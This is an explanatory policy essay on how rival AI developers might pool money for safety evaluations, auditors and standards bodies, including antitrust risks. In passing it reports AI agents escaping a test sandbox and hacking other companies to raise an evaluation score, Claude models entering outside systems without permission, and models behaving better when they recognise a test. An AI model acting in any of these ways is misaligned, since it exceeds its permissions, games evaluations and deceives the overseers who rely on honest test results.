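At first the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund with help from an advisory committee. The committee was to include independent experts, people from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since.

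Meridian stood between the companies and the researchers, much as the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health did for drug companies in the Alzheimer's study. Now the Forum, the companies' own association, pays researchers to develop tests that could embarrass its members. A researcher who hopes for a second grant has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, though the Forum may well choose projects fairly, and the philanthropic donors would presumably object if it didn't. Developers that want an independent administrator would do well to name a backup in advance, in case the first closes.

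### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

Developers can also cooperate without a common fund. When the Forum's founders announced the AI Safety Fund, they were already working on a way to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities in their models, and possible fixes. Seventeen months later, in March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to misuse models, and abilities that could cause serious harm.

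Suppose Google finds a prompt that gets its model to ignore its safeguards. The same prompt might work on Anthropic's model, and Google would lose almost nothing by warning Anthropic. Anthropic has a reason to share warnings in return, since in a group of six the others would soon notice a company that only received them. The companies can't publish a warning about a weakness they haven't fixed, so the public doesn't know how often they use the agreement or whether they hold back their most serious discoveries.

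OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to joint evaluation in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August.

Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, partly on questions designed to test whether a model invents facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of these questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and gave more wrong answers.

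Joint testing can catch blind spots like this one. A company that compares its new model only with its old ones may never notice that all of them guess too readily or refuse too much.

The two companies exchanged staff time and access to their models, and neither paid the other. This was simple to arrange, but it limited what the exercise could achieve. The models were already on the market, so a bad result could not delay their launch. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5, before the companies published their findings.

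Testing in pairs also becomes unwieldy as more companies join. Two developers that test each other carry out two sets of tests. Four developers would need 12, because each has to test the other three, and six would need 30. A shared laboratory could test all six developers' models with six sets. Each company would also have to give only one outside group access to its model, instead of staff from five competitors.

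### Paying into funds that others run

AI developers have given larger sums to projects that someone else controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the first supporters, along with charities and other governments' research bodies. Amazon's contribution included computing time.

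In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and that the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

OpenAI contributed about $7.5 million, three quarters of the total that eight donors had announced for the AI Safety Fund. One gift is weak evidence, and the company had grown enormously since the fund was announced. Still, the gift fits the pattern in the drug consortia, where companies paid more readily when public money increased what their own could achieve and a neutral institution made the decisions.

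Developers have also pooled money to repair software that they all depend on. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money goes through two of the foundation's security projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. It is meant to help the volunteers and small teams who maintain this software, because AI tools now find flaws faster than the maintainers can fix them.

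Rivals can agree on this kind of work because they all use open-source software and hardly any of them competes by selling it. SEMATECH's members could agree on better steppers because they were in the same position with steppers. But the grants pay to protect software against attackers, including those with AI, and not to find out whether a developer's next model is dangerous.

In both cases the companies mostly provide money and leave the decisions to others. This avoids arguments over control, but it also means they have had little practice running anything expensive together.

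### A standards body loses its government partner

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious plan so far. A US-led standards body would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

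Hassabis thought that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire the best technical staff and afford enough computing power to test models on a large scale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes this passage and reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was part of the work. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks had started before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated testing and auditing on September 12.

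The three companies originally wanted the federal government to take part. White House officials had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, and the order stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

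Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a joint AI safety body without government oversight. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and notes that nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers. The companies did not appear to have launched it by early December.

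According to 李, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before developers deploy them, and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and decide which auditors are qualified to check them.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add to the tests it runs. Much of the authority's cost depends on this decision, because a small office can write rules for incident reports, but testing every frontier model requires expensive staff and a great deal of computing power.

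The group was also discussing possible leaders for the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and technology advisers to Presidents Biden and Trump. For scientific advice, it was considering Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people. The names suggest that the companies want a body that both political parties and safety researchers would take seriously.

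On September 13, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who gets to write them. Others worried that the authority would make it harder for some competitors to enter the market, especially developers of open-source models, who might have little say in the standards.

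This worry depends heavily on how the authority defines a frontier model. Meta and many open-source developers would probably avoid the first round of evaluations, though they could face them later if their models became capable enough. A high threshold would leave the three founders paying for tests while Meta competes against them untested, and a low one would make smaller companies meet standards that their largest competitors wrote. The founders had not settled who could join or on what terms. Offering membership and a vote to any developer that crosses the threshold would address part of Gomez's complaint.

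Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public alarm by creating a new organisation, which may do little to solve the problem. This criticism is fair because the Forum's founders promised in 2023 to identify good safety practices and help outsiders test their models, and by 2026 three of them were planning another body to do much the same thing more forcefully.

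### What FINRA has that a private AI body would lack

FINRA is a private non-profit, but Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) give it powers that companies could not create by contract. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. Its more than 3,000 member firms fund most of its work through fees based on factors such as each firm's revenue, trading and number of licensed staff.

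FINRA can fine or expel its members, and an expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. The SEC, a government agency, inspects FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its punishments if a member appeals.

Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983. When it first authorised associations of this kind in 1938, it made membership a club good by allowing members to deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm could stay out, but it then had to trade at the same prices as the public.

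The Standards Authority would begin with neither form of pressure. Suppose its three founders each pay $100 million a year. A founder whose models keep failing could resign, withdraw a third of the budget and keep selling the same models. Losing one unhappy member is a much smaller risk for FINRA, because thousands of others still pay and the firm that leaves has to give up most of its business.

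The founders could try to punish outsiders themselves, for example by agreeing not to supply them with computing power. But the SEC's role also protects self-regulation from antitrust suits, and the AI developers would not have that protection.

Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show the difference. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone and wire connections to a Texas dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law. The SEC had no power to review such decisions, so only a court could check whether the exchange had abused its position.

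In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange's members had fixed the commissions they charged customers. The Supreme Court still rejected the price-fixing claim because Congress had given the SEC authority over those commissions.

A private AI body would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*. If the Standards Authority refused to certify an auditor and the auditor lost its customers, the auditor could sue, and the authority couldn't point to a federal agency that had reviewed its decision. The authority could improve its chances by publishing its criteria, giving reasons and offering an appeal to people who don't work for its members.

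Even a well-funded self-regulator with legal powers can miss problems outside its remit. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without exposing his fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate. An AI body could have a similar gap if it tested models only when they were about to be released to the public, since a developer's staff may use a more capable model for months before anyone else does.

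Some critics think no arrangement of this kind is enough without government backing. Stan reports that Bill Gates said so days before the plan became public. The companies themselves had wanted federal oversight, so they may disagree with their critics on this point less than it seems.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

Five days after the news about the Standards Authority, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during testing. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems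 without permission. These incidents were far smaller than Macondo or Three Mile Island but created some of the same pressure to act.

The accord describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team confirm that this monitoring works. An independent outsider should assess the controls. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

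The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They did not set up a common fund. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". He planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* finds no mechanism for enforcing the accord and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks.

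On December 3, 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company committed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
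| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise without receiving any findings for a year. The last commitment is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

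The timing is also awkward because the auditors arrive a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due, and perhaps before the Standards Authority exists to certify auditors or write common standards. The first auditors may therefore have to measure each company against rules it wrote for itself. A company could also choose an auditor it expects to be lenient.

Nor do the same companies take part in everything:

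| Company | Founding donor to the AI Safety Fund | Planning the Standards Authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies in all three columns, so they would be the obvious members of a larger pool. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had helped stop the executive order. They may have accepted it because it relies on each company to check itself and gives nobody else the power to stop a release.

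The accord could still help pay for shared infrastructure because it gives six companies a reason to buy audits, and independent evaluators have otherwise lacked buyers. Suppose a good set of tests costs $12 million to develop and $1 million to run at each company. If six auditors each develop their own set and test one company, the total cost is $78 million, compared with $18 million if they share one set. Each auditor can still add its own tests and reach its own conclusions.

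Those savings depend on the companies wanting thorough tests. A company that only needs to name an auditor by December 31 can buy something much cheaper.

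## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver for AI safety

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to coordinate how fast they improve their models. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver, meaning an assurance or exemption that would let rivals hold talks or make agreements that might otherwise be illegal. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic and three competitors, claiming the companies had already agreed to slow down. An agreement on pace is very different from a joint fund for safety tests, but the dispute could still discourage developers from setting one up.

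### From a petition to a lawsuit

Pressure for a slowdown had grown over the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

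Amodei published his essay on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's.
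2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei recognised that some kinds of coordination among developers were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that officials would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to join the talks (quoted in Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

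Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. On September 14, Altman said his company planned to act without first getting a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The three companies were planning the standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July.

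On September 18, the subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California.

### What the subscribers claim

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. In their complaint, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would make a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs want treble damages, a jury trial and an injunction ordering the companies to stop.

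According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to rival companies settling safety questions among themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, and they accept that the companies may ask Washington for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares Amodei's fear but opposes his remedy, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety.

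The complaint relies on press reports and executives' own statements, and cites no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public. Amodei's request for a waiver is central to the complaint. The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows they intended to.

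### Good evidence of contact, weaker evidence of a deal

An agreement between rivals can be illegal even if they make it in public. Lehane's confirmation also helps the plaintiffs, because it shows that three of the four companies had been in direct contact and were not just reading one another's posts. If a court found an agreement on pace, it could treat that agreement as an output restriction, and after *Professional Engineers* the companies could not expect the court to accept safety as a defense.

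The plaintiffs will find it harder to show what the companies agreed to do. Amodei described a plan and said that parts of it would need government support, which reads more like a proposal to seek permission than a finished deal. Altman welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, then said OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without waiting for an exemption, by which he could easily have meant common tests. Neither his statement nor Lehane's committed OpenAI to delay any model's release.

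In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit that inferred a conspiracy mainly from the similar behaviour of several telephone companies. The plaintiffs had also quoted a chief executive's remark to a newspaper, but the Court required facts suggesting that the companies had agreed. The *Buist* plaintiffs have more than the *Twombly* plaintiffs had, because the executives in their case were answering one another, but they still need evidence of a promise.

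The complaint also cites the July petition, but this is weak evidence because the employees were asking the government to act. US courts generally protect companies that jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

To estimate the damages, suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less to her. She loses $1 a month, or $12 a year. Ten million such subscribers would lose $120 million a year, and treble damages for one year would be $360 million. But the plaintiffs would first have to prove that the models improved more slowly than they would have without an agreement, and they sued six days after the essay. An injunction requires less proof, since a court can stop an agreement that only threatens to cause a loss.

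Such claims can fail early, as one did in another suit by ChatGPT users. The users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That case concerned a supplier and its customer, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat four direct rivals.

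No ruling in *Buist* had been reported by early December 2026. The plaintiffs seem to have good evidence that the executives communicated, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on anything.

### Officials and critics doubt the companies' motives

Officials showed little sympathy for the companies' request for an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned whether AI companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions that would let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company might want permission to coordinate until Congress passes a law. But Ferguson has reason to be suspicious, because companies with an exemption could set their own limits and might lose interest in stricter government ones.

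The Trump administration went further and called the request "moat-digging". In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had described a much narrower waiver for conversations.

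Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition depends on who has to slow down. Smaller competitors could catch up if only the four leading companies had to, but the leaders would keep their lead if everyone did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Critics can also point to Amodei's essay, which promises developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He could reply, correctly, that no company will agree to a slowdown that ruins it. Competitors outside the agreement would want a say in its terms for the same reason.

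The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition among AI companies reduces risk, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition could reduce risk if customers can leave a developer whose models misbehave, or if different companies' models fail in different ways. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they found different weaknesses. But customers will leave only over failures they notice and care about, and they are much less likely to switch because a model might help a stranger build a weapon.

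A senior US official was more open-minded and said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such work was a problem. The companies could respond by describing a specific joint project.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has better leadership. So even some of the harshest critics of an exemption think developers can talk about safety, as long as somebody sets rules for the talks.

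Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November wanted no more than agency guidance. One did not expect Congress to write a coherent exemption. Another thought short-term politics might shape a statute and new technology might soon make it obsolete, while agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. But guidance wouldn't have stopped private plaintiffs from filing *Buist*.

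### The case for a coordinated pause

Supporters of a pause think safety research needs time to catch up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks AI can complete would become eight times as long in a year, or four times as long if all frontier developers stopped for four of those months.

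Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act independently or deceive anyone in interesting ways. Researchers can now study those problems in real systems, and he believes an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

If one company pauses alone, the others can overtake it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead concludes that a pause would have to cover all the leading developers, and that each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides.

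A pause with written triggers, inspections and penalties for cheating is more likely to hold than a vague promise, but it would also make a lawsuit against the developers easier to win, because it gives a plaintiff clear proof of an agreement and its terms. Such proof is harder to find in *Buist*, because the executives' public statements contain so few terms.

Felstead thinks a court might be more patient with a pause that depends on test results than with the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, because the worst risks from AI would fall largely on people who never bought a model. But he opposes a general exemption for AI companies and thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model passes a defined danger threshold.

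On November 30, Amodei (2026) also outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the general pace of progress. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had taken some first steps in the same direction on its own. But a law may be a long way off. The Associated Press reported that Trump had already rejected calls for regulation in September.

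### Paying for a test is different from agreeing to wait

A slowdown agreement controls what developers sell and when. A shared fund pays for safety tools that developers might not build alone, and leaves each developer free to release its models whenever it likes. If four developers each gave $20 million a year to a laboratory that builds tests for dangerous abilities, there would be more tests, and customers would still get the same models on the same dates, so the developers would not have restricted output.

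Rival developers could also agree to slow down without a shared laboratory, for example by promising not to train a larger model before July. People often discuss the two ideas together because both involve rivals cooperating on safety, but a developer can support either one and reject the other.

The difference can disappear in the details of a fund's rules:

| Rule | Effect on releases |
|---|---|
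| Each member pays $20 million a year | None |
| The laboratory charges $2 million per model, which covers its costs | Very small |
| It charges $200 million per model, far above its costs | Makes each release expensive |
| It can test four models a year, and members may not release untested ones | Limits all members together to four releases |
| A member loses a $100 million deposit if it releases a model that failed | Penalises the release |

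The last three rules could restrict output even if the contract never mentions a slowdown. The limit of four models could arise by accident if members promised to test everything but underfunded the laboratory. A plaintiff might argue that they underfunded it on purpose. Members could avoid this problem by letting a developer release a model without waiting for the laboratory, but the public would then get less protection.

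The deposit is the hardest of these rules to give up because it might stop a dangerous release. But it is also a pause agreement backed by a financial penalty. Developers that want such a penalty would take less legal risk by asking the government to impose it.

Evaluators inside companies raise a similar difficulty. Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any commitments on pace, but a cartel that limits output also needs a way to catch members that cheat. If a jointly funded evaluator told Google that Anthropic was training faster than it had promised, a court might see the evaluator as part of an illegal agreement. An evaluator that reported only safety problems, and only to the company concerned and the government, would be much easier to defend.

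### How the dispute could still discourage pooling

A developer could follow all of these precautions and still worry about being sued. If a court lets *Buist* go ahead, the plaintiffs can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. They began without internal documents, so they might ask for the minutes of joint safety meetings or for messages between engineers working on a shared test. An engineer who had written "we should all hold off until this works" might have meant a test, but her company would have to explain that to a jury.

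Engineers may write fewer messages if they expect lawyers to read them. That would hurt a safety project more than most, because its members need to tell one another plainly what went wrong. Courts can keep dangerous technical details secret, but they can't restore the engineers' candor.

The possible damages matter even to a developer that expects to win. US antitrust law generally allows plaintiffs to collect the whole award from any one of the companies that made the agreement, and that company can't force the others to pay their share. Suppose joining a laboratory would save a developer $30 million, but it expects to spend $15 million defending a lawsuit and sees a 5 percent chance of paying the entire $360 million from the earlier example. The expected cost of the damages is $18 million, which brings the cost of joining to $33 million. That is more than the developer would save, so it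 would stay out.

Filing under the NCRPA can limit the award to the actual loss. The developer would then face a 5 percent chance of paying $120 million, ignoring interest, for an average cost of $6 million. Legal fees would bring the total to $21 million, which is low enough to make joining worthwhile. But if the plaintiffs convinced a court that the laboratory was a cover for a slowdown, the act would not protect the members, and they could still owe $360 million.

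Developers might also become afraid to ask for advice. The *Buist* plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence against the companies, and a future plaintiff could use a request for a business review letter in the same way. The risk should be smaller for a developer that asks about a specific project and waits for the answer before starting, because the complaint relies heavily on the claim that the companies went ahead without one. A company's lawyers may still prefer that it ask nothing and fund its own tests.

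## Which structure could fund evaluations, interpretability tools or secure compute

Developers satisfied with the legal position still have to decide what to fund. Evaluations, interpretability tools and secure compute differ widely in cost and would expose different secrets to rivals, so a fund with a single set of rules would probably suit only one of them.

### Evaluations are cheap to run but need expensive people

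A shared evaluation programme would need tests, computing time to run them, and experts to write new ones and interpret the results. Computing time is fairly cheap. *AutoformBench* (2026), for example, tests whether models can turn advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Running nine models through its 341 tasks cost $125,606, or about $14,000 per model. More than half of that went on 125 tasks that at most one model could solve. Safety testers would probably spend their money similarly, because they most want to know about tasks that models are only just becoming able to do.

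Automated audits, in which software puts a model in invented situations to see whether it misbehaves, can be cheaper still. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a basic audit cost $0.80 to $1.50, and one that used more compute to make the situation realistic cost $19 to $34. The extra spending may be worthwhile because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would. The paper's main results cost about $160,000 in total.

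Neither kind of test measures how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. To measure this, a laboratory might recruit beginners, give half of them access to a model, and compare how far the two groups get with a harmless laboratory biology task. Paying 150 participants $1,500 a week each for eight weeks would cost $1.8 million, and laboratory space and supervision might bring the total to $3 million. This total is a guess, but it suggests that one trial with people could cost as much as running a large automated test on 200 models.

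Expert staff would cost more than any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound). Among the non-profits, METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

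A pool could also pay to develop better auditing methods. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, for example by accounting for all its computing power to check that it had not secretly trained another model. Nobody can do this reliably yet. This work looks precompetitive because every developer with honest safety claims would benefit from a way to prove them.

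Developers that share an evaluator may worry that its staff will carry ideas from one company to another, even by accident. Companies negotiating a merger often use a "clean team", whose members see the other side's confidential information but stay out of decisions where they could misuse it. An evaluator could assign a separate team to each developer, although that would be difficult with so few qualified people.

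The evaluator also has to keep its test questions secret from the developers that fund it, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to answer them.

Developers that don't pay for shared evaluations would be easy to exclude, because only the evaluator's staff would have the tests. But excluding a developer would make the public less safe and save little money, since running an existing suite on one more model might cost only $14,000. A members-only club is therefore a poor fit for evaluations. Evaluators should test every frontier model, and a rule that applies regardless of membership, such as a compulsory levy, should stop developers from leaving others to pay.

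### Paying the examiner without controlling it

An evaluator that depends on developers for money has a reason to please them. The best evidence on how to deal with this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

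The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and received a fixed fee from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements, and accurate auditors earned a bonus in the second year.

According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The dirtiest plants also cut their pollution.

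Honest audits cost more than dishonest ones. Under the old system, plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping tests. The new fee was 45,000 rupees. An unusually cheap AI audit should also raise the suspicion that the auditor skipped tests.

The experiment does not show how much the common pool achieved by itself, because the researchers also changed how they chose, checked and rewarded auditors. The state regulator could also close plants, so an accurate report had consequences that a private AI body might not be able to impose. Still, the results persuaded the regulator to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

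Random assignment needs several auditors, which is a good reason not to put all of the money into one joint laboratory. A fund could pay three or four evaluators and decide which of them tests each model. It would have to make exceptions for specialists. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks and should not be replaced at random by a group that studies deception.

Accountants have another protection that would be hard to copy. According to Brundage and colleagues, they often treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's annual fees. Six developers funding an evaluator equally would each provide almost 17 percent, and if they paid in proportion to revenue, the largest might provide 40 percent. There are too few frontier developers to keep each one's share small, so it matters more that none of them can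 withhold funding.

US law gives this protection to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American companies. Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Companies have to pay the board's fee even if they dislike its work. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the board adopts a budget and a fee to cover its costs, the SEC approves both, and the board divides the fee between public companies and securities dealers. Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) reports that the 2026 fee is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million.

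Such a levy makes the examiner depend on the government instead of the companies. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is 9.4 percent lower than its 2025 budget, and the SEC also approved large cuts to board members' pay. PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* presents the smaller budget as good stewardship, and that may be right. But an administration that wanted AI testers to find fewer problems could use the same power to cut their funding. A law could reduce this risk by fixing the levy for several years at a time.

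The PCAOB also only supervises auditors, and the companies they audit still pay them. It had existed for years before the 2008 financial crisis, yet Brundage and colleagues cite auditing in the run-up to that crisis as an example of "rubber stamping". An AI levy would do more good if it paid the evaluators directly.

An independent board should spend the money. Developers could nominate a few members with technical knowledge, but most members should have no financial tie to any developer. This is hard to arrange because many of the best experts own shares in their former employers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that nobody who leads an audit should own shares in the company under review, and that everyone else involved should disclose theirs. They also recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

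Even a well-funded evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so the evaluator may soften a bad report to keep its access to the next model. Members would have to promise evaluators access for several years and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes. Without that promise, a developer could pay its share of the levy and still deny access to an evaluator whose report embarrassed it.

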